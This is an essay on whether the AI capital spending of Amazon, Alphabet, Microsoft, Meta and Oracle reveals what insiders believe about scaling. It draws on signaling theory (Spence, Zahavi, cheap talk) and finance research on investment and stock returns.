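# AI capital spending as evidence of what insiders believe about scaling

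## The spending, the spenders and the question

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, machines and power equipment. The largest technology companies now spend most of theirs on data centers, chips and electricity supply for artificial intelligence. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a quarterly tally of company accounts, puts the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies' forecasts for the whole year add up to $720-740 billion.

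Many observers treat these sums as evidence about AI itself. They argue that executives may exaggerate, but would not spend hundreds of billions of dollars on something they thought had stopped working. In their view, the people who approve the spending know things that outsiders do not, so if they keep buying chips, they must expect AI to keep improving as it gets more computing power. The argument appeals partly because anyone can read the companies' cash-flow statements, while almost no outsiders can inspect their unreleased models.

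### What insiders know, and why people discount what they say

Scaling means improving AI models by using more computing power and data. Developers can use the extra computing power in training, when they build the model, or later, to let the finished model work longer on each answer. Running a finished model for its users, which is called inference, also requires chips.

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that its prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^(−α), where C is the computing power used in training and α is a small positive number. Each equal percentage cut in error therefore requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. If one cut takes ten times as much computing power as before, the next cut of the same size takes ten times as much again, so testing whether the pattern still holds gets steadily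 more expensive. The formula covers only prediction error, not whether a lower error leads to abilities that customers will pay for.

The AI labs that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the first to learn whether scaling is working. They can train small models to forecast how well a large one will perform, watch its error fall during an expensive training run, and test the finished model before anyone outside sees it. These results are private information, available only to insiders.

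The companies with the largest capital spending do not all have the same access to inside information about model progress. They are hyperscalers, which run computing infrastructure at the largest scale, and the group usually includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Alphabet and Meta train leading models themselves. Amazon and Microsoft also develop models, but they have close ties to outside labs and probably learn a good deal from them. Oracle mainly rents out capacity, so its executives know what customers have signed up for but not necessarily how the next model is progressing.

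Asking insiders what they believe about scaling would not settle the question, because they have reason to sound confident whatever they believe. Labs raise money on expectations of progress, executives own shares, and cloud companies sell the computing power that scaling consumes. "Our investments are paying off," Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in the third-quarter results that Meta (2026) published in October. He may well be right, but his statement comes close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that has the same consequences for the speaker whether or not it is true.

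### Forecasts, commitments and cash

News reports often run together several kinds of number, and some are much nearer to talk than others.

Capex guidance is a company's public forecast of its capex, usually given with its quarterly results. Companies don't promise to meet it, and Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) opens with the standard legal notice that forward-looking statements rest on "current expectations and assumptions that are subject to a number of risks". Guidance given late in the year still tends to be accurate, because the company has already spent most of the money. In October 2025 Quartz reported an Alphabet forecast of $91-93 billion for that year, and Meta (2025) forecast $70-72 billion. Alphabet spent about $91 billion and Meta about $72 billion.

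The 2026 guidance fits less well with spending so far. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, on Fitzgerald's count, which leaves $205-225 billion for the last quarter. Alphabet would have to increase its spending from $51 billion in the third quarter to between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth to reach its range. Amazon's unchanged forecast implies a drop of about 37% in a single quarter, according to the Chinese financial journalist 董 in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*. Either Amazon is about to cut spending sharply, which would be hard to reconcile with its statements about unmet demand, or the forecast is out of date.

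A purchase commitment is a signed obligation to buy chips, energy or computing capacity in the future. It is firmer than guidance but does not yet count as capex. These obligations can far exceed annual capex. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of them at the end of September 2026.

Free cash flow, the cash left from a company's operations after capex, shows the strain of that spending sooner than profit does. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Yet Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that its capex came to 121% of the cash its operations brought in. Both can be true because Alphabet pays for an asset at once, but accountants spread the cost over the asset's useful life, which is generally six years for its servers and between seven and forty for its data centers.

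The four companies' combined free cash flow fell 70%, to $62.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026 from $209.1 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Most of the fall came in the latest quarter, since the twelve-month figure was still $150.6 billion at the end of June. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. It is now much harder for a skeptic to argue that these companies are only spending spare cash.

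### Where the money comes from and where it goes

In the simplest version, people and businesses pay for AI services, labs use that income to rent computing power from hyperscalers, and hyperscalers pay chip makers such as Nvidia, construction firms and power suppliers. Most of the hardware ages quickly. About three quarters of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2026 went into chips and other short-lived assets, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. Companies have to recover the cost of such assets within a few years, but they have longer to recover the cost of a building.

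Income from customers does not cover the spending, so outsiders supply some of the money. Investors fund the labs, and lenders increasingly fund the hyperscalers. Amazon took on $48.1 billion of new long-term debt in the third quarter, 董 reports, and arranged a separate $8 billion vehicle to buy Nvidia chips. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the same quarter. Bondholders have not seen unreleased models, so the more of the money outsiders supply, the more the total reflects their judgment as well as that of insiders.

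The companies in the chain also own stakes in one another and buy from one another. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, whose models it also sells. Amazon (2026) also listed new third-quarter cloud agreements with companies including Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products, which makes it harder to tell whose belief a purchase reflects.

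### Five companies, 2022 to 2026

The table gives annual capex in billions of dollars, rounded. The companies reported the totals up to 2025. The last column is their guidance as of October 2026, except for Oracle.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 58 | 48 | 78 | 128 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195-205 |
| Microsoft (calendar years) | 28 | 41 | 76 | 118 | about 170 |
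| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135-145 |
| These four together | about 150 | about 150 | about 245 | about 410 | 720-740 |
| Oracle (fiscal years ending in May) | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 28.5 in June-August alone |

The four companies' spending was flat between 2022 and 2023 and has since grown almost fivefold. Oracle's spending started far lower and has grown faster. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) reported that Oracle spent $28.5 billion in one quarter. That is more than it spent in all of fiscal 2025.

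The rows measure slightly different things. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its row adds up calendar quarters to match the other three. A bigger difference is how the companies count finance leases, which are long rentals accounted for much like purchases on credit. Microsoft includes them in its headline figure, which was $45.2 billion for the third quarter of 2026, while its cash payments for property and equipment were $39.4 billion. Meta includes the principal it repays on such leases during the period, and Alphabet counts only purchases.

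There are at least three figures for Amazon's capital spending in the same quarter. Fitzgerald includes finance leases and gets $78.7 billion. Excluding them gives $77.3 billion, and subtracting sale proceeds and incentives, as Amazon does when it calculates free cash flow, leaves $75.9 billion. The table uses this net definition for Amazon's past years, which is the main reason the four-company total for 2024 is about $245 billion here, while Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion.

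None of these totals is a pure measure of AI spending either. Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and on Fitzgerald's figures its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for only about 65% of third-quarter capex. Capex can also understate AI spending. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion and will lease the finished buildings, so much of the construction spending is not counted in Meta's capex. Alphabet has been renting extra capacity from other cloud companies, according to S&P Global (2026). Any one cell is likely to be off by several billion dollars in either direction. Errors of that size would not change the trend, but they are a reason to be wary of treating a small revision as evidence of what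 insiders believe.

### Three beliefs behind one number

The everyday argument moves from "they are spending" to "they expect AI to keep improving". On the way it runs together three different claims:

- Insiders expect models to improve as developers apply more computing power (the improvement claim).
- Insiders expect customers to want more computing power (the demand claim).
- Insiders expect the investment to earn an adequate return (the return claim).

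Executives talk to investors mostly about demand and return. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, as saying, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." When Amazon announced its first spending plan for 2026, it cited strong demand for its existing products, new opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites, and the long-term return it expected. Fitzgerald counts how often the companies mention superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google in October 2026. Meta is a partial exception, since it attributed the growth in its 2026 capex to its Superintelligence Labs as well as to its core business. What companies say on earnings calls is weak evidence of what executives privately think, because the calls exist to reassure shareholders about money.

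Demand for inference could keep growing even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because businesses that have barely begun to use the existing ones could go on adopting them for years. A hyperscaler that expected this would keep building data centers.

AI can also improve without increasing demand for chips. The computing power a service needs is the amount of use multiplied by the computing power per use, which can fall quickly. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient to run within a year. If that gain came entirely from needing less computing power, use would have to grow more than tenfold before Muse needed more than it does now.

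Better models and rising demand do not guarantee a return, because competitors with the same chips can drive down prices. Outside investors seem aware of this risk. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, yet Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after the results, partly because its search business had slowed. 董 argues that each dollar AWS stands to gain comes with nearly four dollars of new spending. That ratio compares gains over a short period with the cost of equipment that will last for years, so it cannot show by itself that the investment is a bad one.

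A company that invests for profit has to believe something like the return claim, which means it must also expect enough demand at a good enough price. It does not have to believe that models will improve, though that is what most people want to learn from the spending. The improvement claim may still be part of its reasoning. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, forecasts that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and that forecast is easier to defend if models keep getting better at work that customers will pay for. But an outsider who sees only the capital spending cannot tell how much of the forecast depends on better models and how much on wider use of the ones Amazon already sells.

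## When an expensive action reveals a belief

Heavy capital spending reveals a company's confidence only if a less confident company would have refused to spend as much. The usual argument from capex relies on the size of the spending, on the grounds that no company would spend so much unless it were confident. Economists worked out the logic of this condition half a century ago, in a model of people looking for jobs.

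### Spence's job applicants

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can identify able applicants when it cannot observe ability before hiring. In his main example, a low-ability worker is worth 1 to the employer and a high-ability worker is worth 2. Education doesn't make either worker more productive, but each unit of it costs a low-ability worker 1 in money and effort and a high-ability worker only half that.

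Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs a low-ability worker 1.5 and a high-ability worker 0.75, so only the high-ability worker enrolls. The employer can then tell the two apart by their education, as it could with any requirement between 1 and 2 units. Economists call this a separating outcome, because people with different private information act differently. In a pooling outcome they all act alike, so the action reveals nothing about that information.

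Pooling can be expensive too. Suppose half the applicants have low ability, and the employer pays the average value of 1.5 to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. Education now raises pay by 0.5 and costs 0.4 for low-ability applicants and 0.2 for the others, so everyone buys it. The employer therefore learns nothing about who has high ability. An observer who took the spending as proof of high ability would be wrong about half the applicants.

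An expensive action reveals a quality only if it costs more, or earns less, for people who lack that quality, and the difference is large enough to deter them. With AI spending, most of the difference has to come from expected earnings, since chip makers do not charge pessimists more. The spending therefore reveals belief in scaling only if doubters would expect too little income from the same chips to justify buying them.

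Spence also noted that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone invests in it and it may stop working as a signal. Building data centers could also stop signaling a belief in scaling if customers are already waiting for capacity, because executives who doubt scaling would then build too.

### What the peacock's tail proves

Biologists reached a similar idea separately. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that a peacock's tail attracts females because it is a handicap. Long, bright plumes make the bird easier for predators to see and catch, so a male that has survived with them has passed a test. The test shows only that the male is above some level of quality, so a female cannot tell which of several males with equally long tails is best.

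Many people took from this the slogan that signals are honest because they are costly, which Penn and Számadó (2019) argue is wrong in *The Handicap Principle*. The later theoretical work they review found that honesty depends on how much a cheat would lose, and that the costs honest signalers actually incur are neither sufficient nor necessary to keep signals honest. The slogan is close to how many people now read capex.

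Penn and Számadó describe one model with no signaling costs. Two animals compete for food, and before any fight each can signal "strong" or "weak." A weak animal that pretends to be strong can scare off other weak ones, but it may have to fight a strong one. If the expected injury outweighs the extra food, weak animals do best to signal truthfully. Penn and Számadó add that signals can also be honest because signalers differ in how much they benefit. A company buying chips at the market price is in this situation.

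The strength of AI spending as evidence of belief depends on how much a company that privately expected disappointment would have lost by spending the same amount. The hundreds of billions in cash-flow statements don't measure that loss, and no company publishes it.

### Spending that nobody means as a message

In Spence's model, education raises wages only because employers draw conclusions from it. Most capex is different, because a data center can serve customers and earn rent even if no outsider ever learns that it exists. Inferring what someone believes or wants from a choice of this kind relies on revealed preference, and the person choosing may not care who is watching. A choice is a signal in Spence's sense if its payoff depends on an audience drawing the right conclusion, whatever the person intends. Spence remarked that a student "need not think of himself as signaling".

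One advantage of revealed preference as evidence is that a company has no reason to fake its choices if it gains nothing from being believed. A well-known weakness is that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believed. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi, mistaking it for avocado cream. It would be wrong to conclude that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful.

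Inferring a company's beliefs from its capital spending requires knowing what the company stood to gain or lose. A company that would build at a 10% chance of success can spend the same amount as one that would require a 60% chance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that institutions, unlike people, have no states of mind, so observers can only infer their preferences from their choices. The same caution applies to a company's beliefs. "Microsoft expects" is shorthand for an assumption that would make Microsoft's spending sensible, and the executives and directors who approved the spending may not all share that assumption.

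Announcements are more often signals in the strict sense. A company may publicize an enormous planned site to make rivals scale back their plans or to attract researchers who want computing power. It may also need to convince lenders and shareholders before it can pay for the site. These benefits depend on the audience believing the announcement, which gives the company a reason to exaggerate. Construction can serve the same purpose, and finance researchers have modeled managers who invest partly to influence investors.

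How much an announcement reveals depends on what it would cost to back out. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways national leaders can make a threat or promise credible. They can sink costs by paying up front for something such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they do not follow through.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more kinds of signaling cost. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. The sender pays reducible costs at the start but can offset them later by following through.

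A single data center project can involve all four of Quek's costly signals. The press release ties the company's hands a little, because canceling would be embarrassing. Early spending on land and transformers is partly a reducible cost, since these purchases make the project cheaper to finish but lose much of their value if the company abandons it. Specialized construction work is closer to a sunk cost, and a long electricity contract is an installment cost if the company cannot escape it. Quek separates the announcement of a base from its construction, and news reports about AI would be clearer if they did the same for data centers.

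Quek also tested how people react to such signals in online experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war, and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. For three of the mechanisms, low-cost threats were no more believable than free ones, and only a high cost made them more believable. Reducible costs made threats more believable even when the costs were low. However, the experiments only measured which threats people find convincing, and a country may not carry out a convincing threat.

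### The odds at which building pays

A small example shows how much a decision to build can reveal. Suppose a data center costs I = 100. If demand for it arrives, it will be worth V = 300 to the company. If demand does not arrive, the company can sell or reuse what it has built for a share s = 0.4 of the cost, which is 40. The executives put the probability of demand at p. Their expected profit is

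pV + (1 − p)sI − I

and building pays when this is above zero, which means when

p > (1 − s)I / (V − sI) = 60/260, or about 23%.

The numerator is the loss if demand fails to arrive, and the denominator is the difference between the good outcome and the bad one. At p = 25% the expected profit is 5, so executives who think the project will probably fail should still build. Executives who are 95% sure of demand would build the same data center, so an outsider who sees it built learns only that p is above 23%.

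Even that assumes the outsider knows V and s. The table shows the lowest p at which building is worthwhile for other values of V and s, with the cost still at 100.

| Value if demand arrives (V) | Nothing recoverable (s = 0) | 40% recoverable (s = 0.4) | 80% recoverable (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 55% | 29% |
| 300 | 33% | 23% | 9% |
| 600 | 17% | 11% | 4% |

In the top left cell, building is strong evidence, because the executives must think demand is at least twice as likely as not. In the bottom right cell, almost anyone would build, a pooling outcome that can occur however many billions the project costs.

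Outsiders can only guess which cell a real company is in. V may include benefits that no accounts list separately, such as keeping a search engine or an office suite competitive. The salvage share, s, depends on the mix of assets, since a building with a power connection should hold its value better than the chips inside it. If demand fails for the whole industry, many companies will try to sell the same chips at once, so s may be much lower than today's resale prices suggest. Executives who allow for that need a higher p before they build, which makes their decision to build more informative.

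The threshold is lower when a lender or partner absorbs part of the loss, or when a company that waited would lose its customers to a rival.

The size of a company's spending gives some information about its beliefs if returns diminish. Suppose a second data center would be worth only 150 if demand arrived, because the first had already taken the best customers. A company that builds both shows that it puts p, the probability that demand arrives, above 55%, compared with 23% for a company that builds only one. The least attractive project in a budget is therefore the most informative, but outsiders usually see only the total.

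Since p is the probability of demand, the threshold bears on the demand claim and not directly on the improvement claim.

### How talk compares

Talk can also carry information, even when it is free. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They found that the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

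*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the result with a job applicant called Sally. If Sally wants whichever job suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claims. If her interests only partly match the employer's, the employer can believe her as long as she is vague, and the further their interests diverge, the vaguer she has to be.

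The same model applies to an executive who knows p and investors who initially consider every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The executive wants them to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. Precise claims cannot work, because the executive would add 10 points, investors would learn to subtract them, and the executive would then add 20. But two rough messages can work, with "weak" meaning below 30% and "strong" meaning anything higher. Investors then estimate the middle of the range they hear, which is 15% for "weak" and 65% for "strong".

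An executive whose true figure is 20% wants investors to believe 30%. The honest message leads investors to estimate 15%, which is closer to 30% than the 65% they would estimate from the other message, so the executive does better by being honest. If the executive wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, investors could no longer learn anything from even these two messages.

In this example, the word "strong" reveals that p is above 30%, which is slightly more than the data center revealed. Expensive actions can be less informative than words, but they can still reveal something when the executive wants to mislead, as long as the threshold is high enough to stop a doubter.

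Lying to investors can also have consequences. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from lying without penalty to being unable to lie, and earnings calls fall somewhere in between. American investors can sue over false statements that mattered to them, although the law gives much more protection to forecasts that come with suitable warnings. Alphabet would therefore run a serious legal risk if it invented its $924 billion of purchase commitments, but very little if it sounded too hopeful about AI.

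Executives who mislead analysts also risk their reputations. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, counts a statement as a costly signal if whoever makes it would lose money, reputation or political standing by backing down. Spence left reputation out of his model because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one, but finance chiefs face many of the same analysts every quarter. If a finance chief reported a shortage of capacity while servers stood idle, analysts would probably find out from weak cloud revenue within a year.

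A finance chief's specific statement about present demand can be better evidence of that demand than capital spending is. Predictions about what AI will be able to do in ten years are much less risky to make, because the speaker may have retired before anyone can check them.

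## What finance research says about investment as a signal

In the 1970s, finance researchers began applying Spence's reasoning to companies, with managers in place of job applicants and investors in place of employers. Managers usually know more about their company's prospects than investors do, and they want a high share price whatever those prospects are. The early models covered how companies raise money and pay it out, and later models covered investment itself.

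### Owners' stakes, debt and share sales

Leland and Pyle (1977) considered an entrepreneur who sells part of a new business to outsiders. Keeping a large stake is risky because it ties up the entrepreneur's wealth in a single project, and an entrepreneur who expects the project to do well is more willing to take that risk. Investors can therefore treat a larger stake as a sign of a better project.

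Ross (1977) made a similar argument about debt. If managers suffer personally when their company goes bankrupt, managers of companies with poor prospects will borrow less than managers of companies with good ones. By this logic, Amazon's heavy borrowing in 2026 is weak evidence of its confidence in AI, since Amazon could probably repay the money from its other businesses if its AI investments did poorly.

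Selling shares tends to be bad news, and Myers and Majluf (1984) explained why. Suppose a company's existing business is worth either 200 or 100, with equal odds, and only its managers know which. They can sell new shares to raise 100 and build something worth 110. Investors expect the whole company to be worth 260 afterward, so they want about 38% of it in return for their 100.

If the existing business is really worth 200, the whole company will be worth 310, and the original shareholders' 62% will be worth about 191, less than the 200 they would have had without the project. Managers acting for these shareholders will sell new shares only if the existing business is worth 100, and investors who understand this will lower their valuation as soon as the company announces a sale. A company that can pay for the project from its own cash avoids the problem. The largest hyperscalers used to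 fit this description well, but they fit it less well now that several spend more than their operations bring in.

Miller and Rock (1985) started from the identity that cash from operations plus new money from outside equals investment plus payments to shareholders. If investors already know a company's planned investment, they can infer from an unexpected request for outside money that its operations brought in less than they thought. With AI, planned investment has been rising along with borrowing, so investors can't infer disappointing income from the borrowing alone.

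In *The Relationship between the Level of Capital Expenditures and Firm Value*, Trueman (1986) modeled capex itself as a signal. Managers need outside money for a project whose prospects they know better than investors do. Trueman found that the amount they invest can reveal their information perfectly, with higher spending indicating better prospects. This is the closest the early theory comes to the popular argument about AI. The result depends on Spence's condition, because managers with a poor project must find it too expensive to copy the budget of managers with a good one.

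### Visible spending and hidden returns

Bebchuk and Stole (1993) showed that managers who care about today's share price may invest too little or too much, depending on what investors can see. They invest too little when investors cannot observe long-term investment, because a cut improves current results and nobody notices what the company has given up. They invest too much when investors can observe the investment but not how productive it is, because investors take high spending as a sign of good opportunities.

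A made-up example shows how the overinvestment arises. A strong company and a weak one can each build one or two data centers, with these eventual profits:

| | One data center | Two data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong company | 100 | 90 |
| Weak company | 20 | −60 |

Each company would make more money by building only one data center. But suppose investors can see how many data centers a company has but not what they will earn, and they assume that any company with two is strong. Suppose also that managers care equally about the company's current market value and its eventual profit.

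If the strong company builds one data center, investors mistake it for the weak company and value it at 20, although it will eventually earn 100. The average of the two is 60. If it builds two, investors value it at 90 and it eventually earns 90, so it builds two. The weak company could also reach a value of 90 by building two, but it would later lose 60, for an average of 15. It builds one instead, because that gives it 20 both now and later.

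In this example, investors are right that the company with two data centers is strong, but they would be wrong to think its managers expect the second one to pay for itself. The managers know it will reduce profit by 10. The break-even calculation in the previous section depends on the assumption that companies build only what they expect to be profitable, which fails if managers also build to impress investors. If managers gave today's share price more than about 53% of the weight, the weak company's managers would be tempted to build a second data center too, and investors could no longer use the number of data centers to tell which company is strong.

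AI capex fits Bebchuk and Stole's conditions for overinvestment fairly well. Companies publish the total every quarter, while outsiders can only guess what a particular data center will earn. The prediction also requires managers to care about the current share price and investors to treat spending as good news. Outsiders have a much harder time seeing other AI investment, such as the share of chips a company reserves for research that may take years to pay off. Under the same theory, a company could build too many data centers while doing too little of that research.

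Investment may be a signal to employees as well as investors. In the model in *Firm Investment and Stakeholder Choices* (Almazan, Chen and Titman, 2017), employees work harder when executives' investment choices convey good news, which can again lead to overinvestment. An AI company competing for researchers has a clear reason to want its staff to think it is winning.

Cutting investment can also signal strength. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) studies companies whose share prices came under pressure after a 2003 scandal over illegal trading at American mutual funds. Investors withdrew money from the accused funds, which then sold shares in companies unconnected to the scandal.

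Companies in which the accused funds held more shares were more likely to cut research and development and meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. A one-standard-deviation increase in the funds' holdings raised the probability of this by 16.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 11.2%. The more exposed companies that did this had better share returns when they announced their earnings and over the next three years.

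Aghamolla and colleagues explain that a company with a temporary problem can reach its earnings forecast by cutting R&D, while a company with a lasting problem would find the same cut too costly. The strongest companies don't need to cut at all. Cutting data center spending would help less in reaching a forecast, because accountants spread the cost over several years. Canceling $6 billion of servers with a six-year life would raise the first year's profit by only about $1 billion. But it would improve free cash flow by the full $6 billion, so a hyperscaler could cut capex to reassure investors about cash without having lost faith in AI.

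### How share prices react to spending plans

Investors seem to learn something from capex announcements. In *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm*, McConnell and Muscarella (1985) studied announcements made between 1975 and 1981, 547 by industrial companies and 111 by public utilities. They treated any change from the previous budget as a surprise and measured share returns over two days.

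| Announcement | Industrial companies | Public utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Higher budget | +1.21% | −0.09% |
| Lower budget | −1.52% | −0.13% |

A normal two-day return was between 0.1% and 0.2%, so the industrial companies' shares moved noticeably and the utilities' did not. McConnell and Muscarella had expected this difference because regulators set utilities' prices so that investors earn roughly the return they require and no more. A larger budget should therefore not make a utility more valuable.

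By contrast, shares fell 0.55% on average after 84 announcements of increased budgets for exploration and development, largely an oil-industry activity. Investors apparently welcomed more spending only where they expected it to earn a good return.

However, Titman, Wei and Xie (2003) note in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns* that companies are more likely to announce spending they expect investors to like. A favorable reaction also shows only what investors inferred that day, and they may have been too optimistic.

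### What tends to follow heavy investment

Titman and colleagues looked at longer periods, comparing each company's capex as a share of sales with its own average over the previous three years. By this measure, a company that usually spends 10% of sales and then spends 20% has doubled its investment. The sample averaged about 1,635 American companies a year, with share returns from 1973 to 1996.

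One study sorted companies into five groups each year by how much they invested relative to their own past. Shareholders in the two lowest groups earned about 2% a year more than shareholders in the two highest, after adjusting for company size, valuation and recent share performance. The low-investment companies stayed ahead for five years.

The gap was about 2.7% a year among companies with high cash flow and 0.9% among those with low cash flow. It was also larger for companies with little debt. These differences are suggestive at best, since they were only marginally significant even after a further adjustment for risk. Still, the largest hyperscalers began the AI boom with plenty of cash, so the less favorable results for companies with high cash flow are probably more relevant to them.

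The same pattern appears in the market as a whole. *Investment Plans and Stock Returns* (Lamont, 1999) used a US government survey that asked companies at the beginning of each year about their capex plans. From 1948 to 1993, the plans explained more than three quarters of the variation in the growth of actual investment. Higher planned investment tended to precede lower stock returns. Capex guidance is the nearest modern equivalent to these plans, although it covers far fewer companies.

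In *Aggregate Investment and Investor Sentiment* (2014), Arif and Lee added up investment from companies' accounts and found that high investment preceded lower stock returns in most developed countries. It also preceded more disappointing earnings and slower economic growth. So companies collectively may not invest most when their prospects are best.

Li, Wang and Yu (2021), in *Aggregate expected investment growth and stock market returns*, found a problem with Lamont's timing. The government usually collected the survey in February or March, but many of Lamont's tests used it to predict returns from January onward, before investors could have known the answers. They therefore estimated expected investment growth from information available at the time, such as past share returns and cash flow. Their measure accounted for 18.2% of the variation in market returns over the following year,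 or 14.4% for years not used to fit the model. That is strong for a stock market forecast, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

### Why returns might be low

One explanation does not require anyone to have made a mistake. The cost of capital is the return investors require for their money. Suppose a project costs 100 and will pay 106 a year later. A company should reject it if investors require 8% and accept it if they require 5%. When the cost of capital falls, companies therefore invest more, and shareholders later earn less because they accepted a lower return. Lamont (2000) favored this kind of explanation in the published version of the survey study.

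Executives and investors may also be too optimistic at the same time. Companies then invest heavily and share prices rise too far, and both investment and share prices fall when profits disappoint. Or managers may waste money, perhaps because they enjoy running a larger company, while shareholders are slow to notice.

What AI spending shows about executives' beliefs depends on which of these explanations is right. If financing has become cheaper, companies may build more data centers without becoming more confident about AI. If executives are too optimistic, their spending reflects what they believe, but they are wrong. If they are wasting money, they may not believe in the investment.

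Titman and colleagues found evidence that lower required returns do not fully explain why shareholders earned less at companies that invested heavily. If they did, the gap should have built up fairly evenly over the year. But about 24% of the first-year gap arose in the 12 trading days around quarterly earnings announcements, which seem to have disappointed shareholders. The gap also disappeared between 1984 and 1989, when hostile takeovers were common and managers who wasted money risked losing their jobs. This fits the explanation that managers were wasting money, though it is a single episode.

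Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the whole market. High expected investment was not reliably followed by disappointing earnings announcements, and the market-wide measure predicted returns in particular industries better than the industries' own investment plans did. If overexcitement about particular industries were the cause, the industries' plans should have been the better predictor. Li and colleagues therefore favor the cost of capital as the explanation, without ruling out overoptimism. Arif and Lee lean toward overoptimism. The two papers' conclusions could both be right, because Arif and Lee measured money already spent, while Li and colleagues estimated future growth in spending.

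All these studies cover financial outcomes, mostly shareholder returns. They did not examine whether the technology that companies invested in improved as managers had hoped. Shareholders can lose money on a technology that works well, for instance if they paid too much for their shares. The findings are therefore relevant to the return claim but give little reason to doubt that AI models will improve.

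### Investing to please the stock market

Managers may also invest because the stock market currently likes a particular kind of spending, which finance researchers call catering. Polk and Sapienza, in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, modeled a company that the market overvalues by a fraction α. The overvaluation fades at a rate p, and shareholders need to sell at a rate q. A manager acting for these shareholders keeps investing until an extra dollar of spending adds only 1/γ dollars of true value, where

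γ = 1 + αq/(q + p).

If the market values the company correctly, α is zero and the last dollar invested must add a full dollar of value. If the market overvalues the company by 30% and q equals p, γ is 1.15, so the manager will accept projects that add only 87 cents per dollar invested. Shareholders who sell early enough gain from this at the expense of whoever buys their shares.

Testing the idea requires some way to spot overvalued companies. Polk and Sapienza looked for unusually high accruals, which are profits a company has recorded without yet receiving the cash. Earlier researchers had found that shares in companies with unusually high accruals tend to do badly later. In data from 1963 to 2000, a company whose unusual accruals were one standard deviation higher invested about 7% more than average.

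The effect was still about 5% among companies that were not selling shares, so catering does not depend on raising money at an inflated price. The effect was nearly twice as strong among companies that spent heavily on R&D, whose projects are harder for outsiders to value. Low share returns followed high investment mainly in this group. Polk and Sapienza acknowledge that unmeasured differences in risk could explain such results.

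The hyperscalers spend heavily on research, so catering to investors could plausibly account for some of their capex. This motive should weaken when investors stop rewarding the spending. Alphabet's shares fell after its third-quarter results, but the slowdown in search was partly responsible, so the fall doesn't clearly show what investors thought of its capex. A better test would be whether companies keep raising their budgets after investors have repeatedly punished them for doing so.

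### A yellow flag

Owen Lamont, by then a portfolio manager at the investment firm Acadian, applied this research to AI in the firm's *Massive AI spending* (2025). He expected below-average stock returns over the following year because companies were planning so much investment. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, instead rose about 16% in 2025. One good year doesn't refute a forecasting rule that leaves most of the variation in returns unexplained, but it does show how little the rule helps predict any particular year.

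Lamont put little weight on capex alone, calling it "only a yellow flag for the stock market, not a red flag". Lamont's main reassurance was that companies were not selling many new shares. Executives tend to issue shares when the price is too high, but there had been no wave of new stock market listings, and established companies were still buying back their own shares.

The essay for Acadian also gives a reason to be less reassured by the lack of share sales. Executives who are as overoptimistic as their investors will not think their shares are overpriced, so they will see no reason to sell. In that case, the lack of sales would be evidence that executives believed in the spending, but not that they were right.

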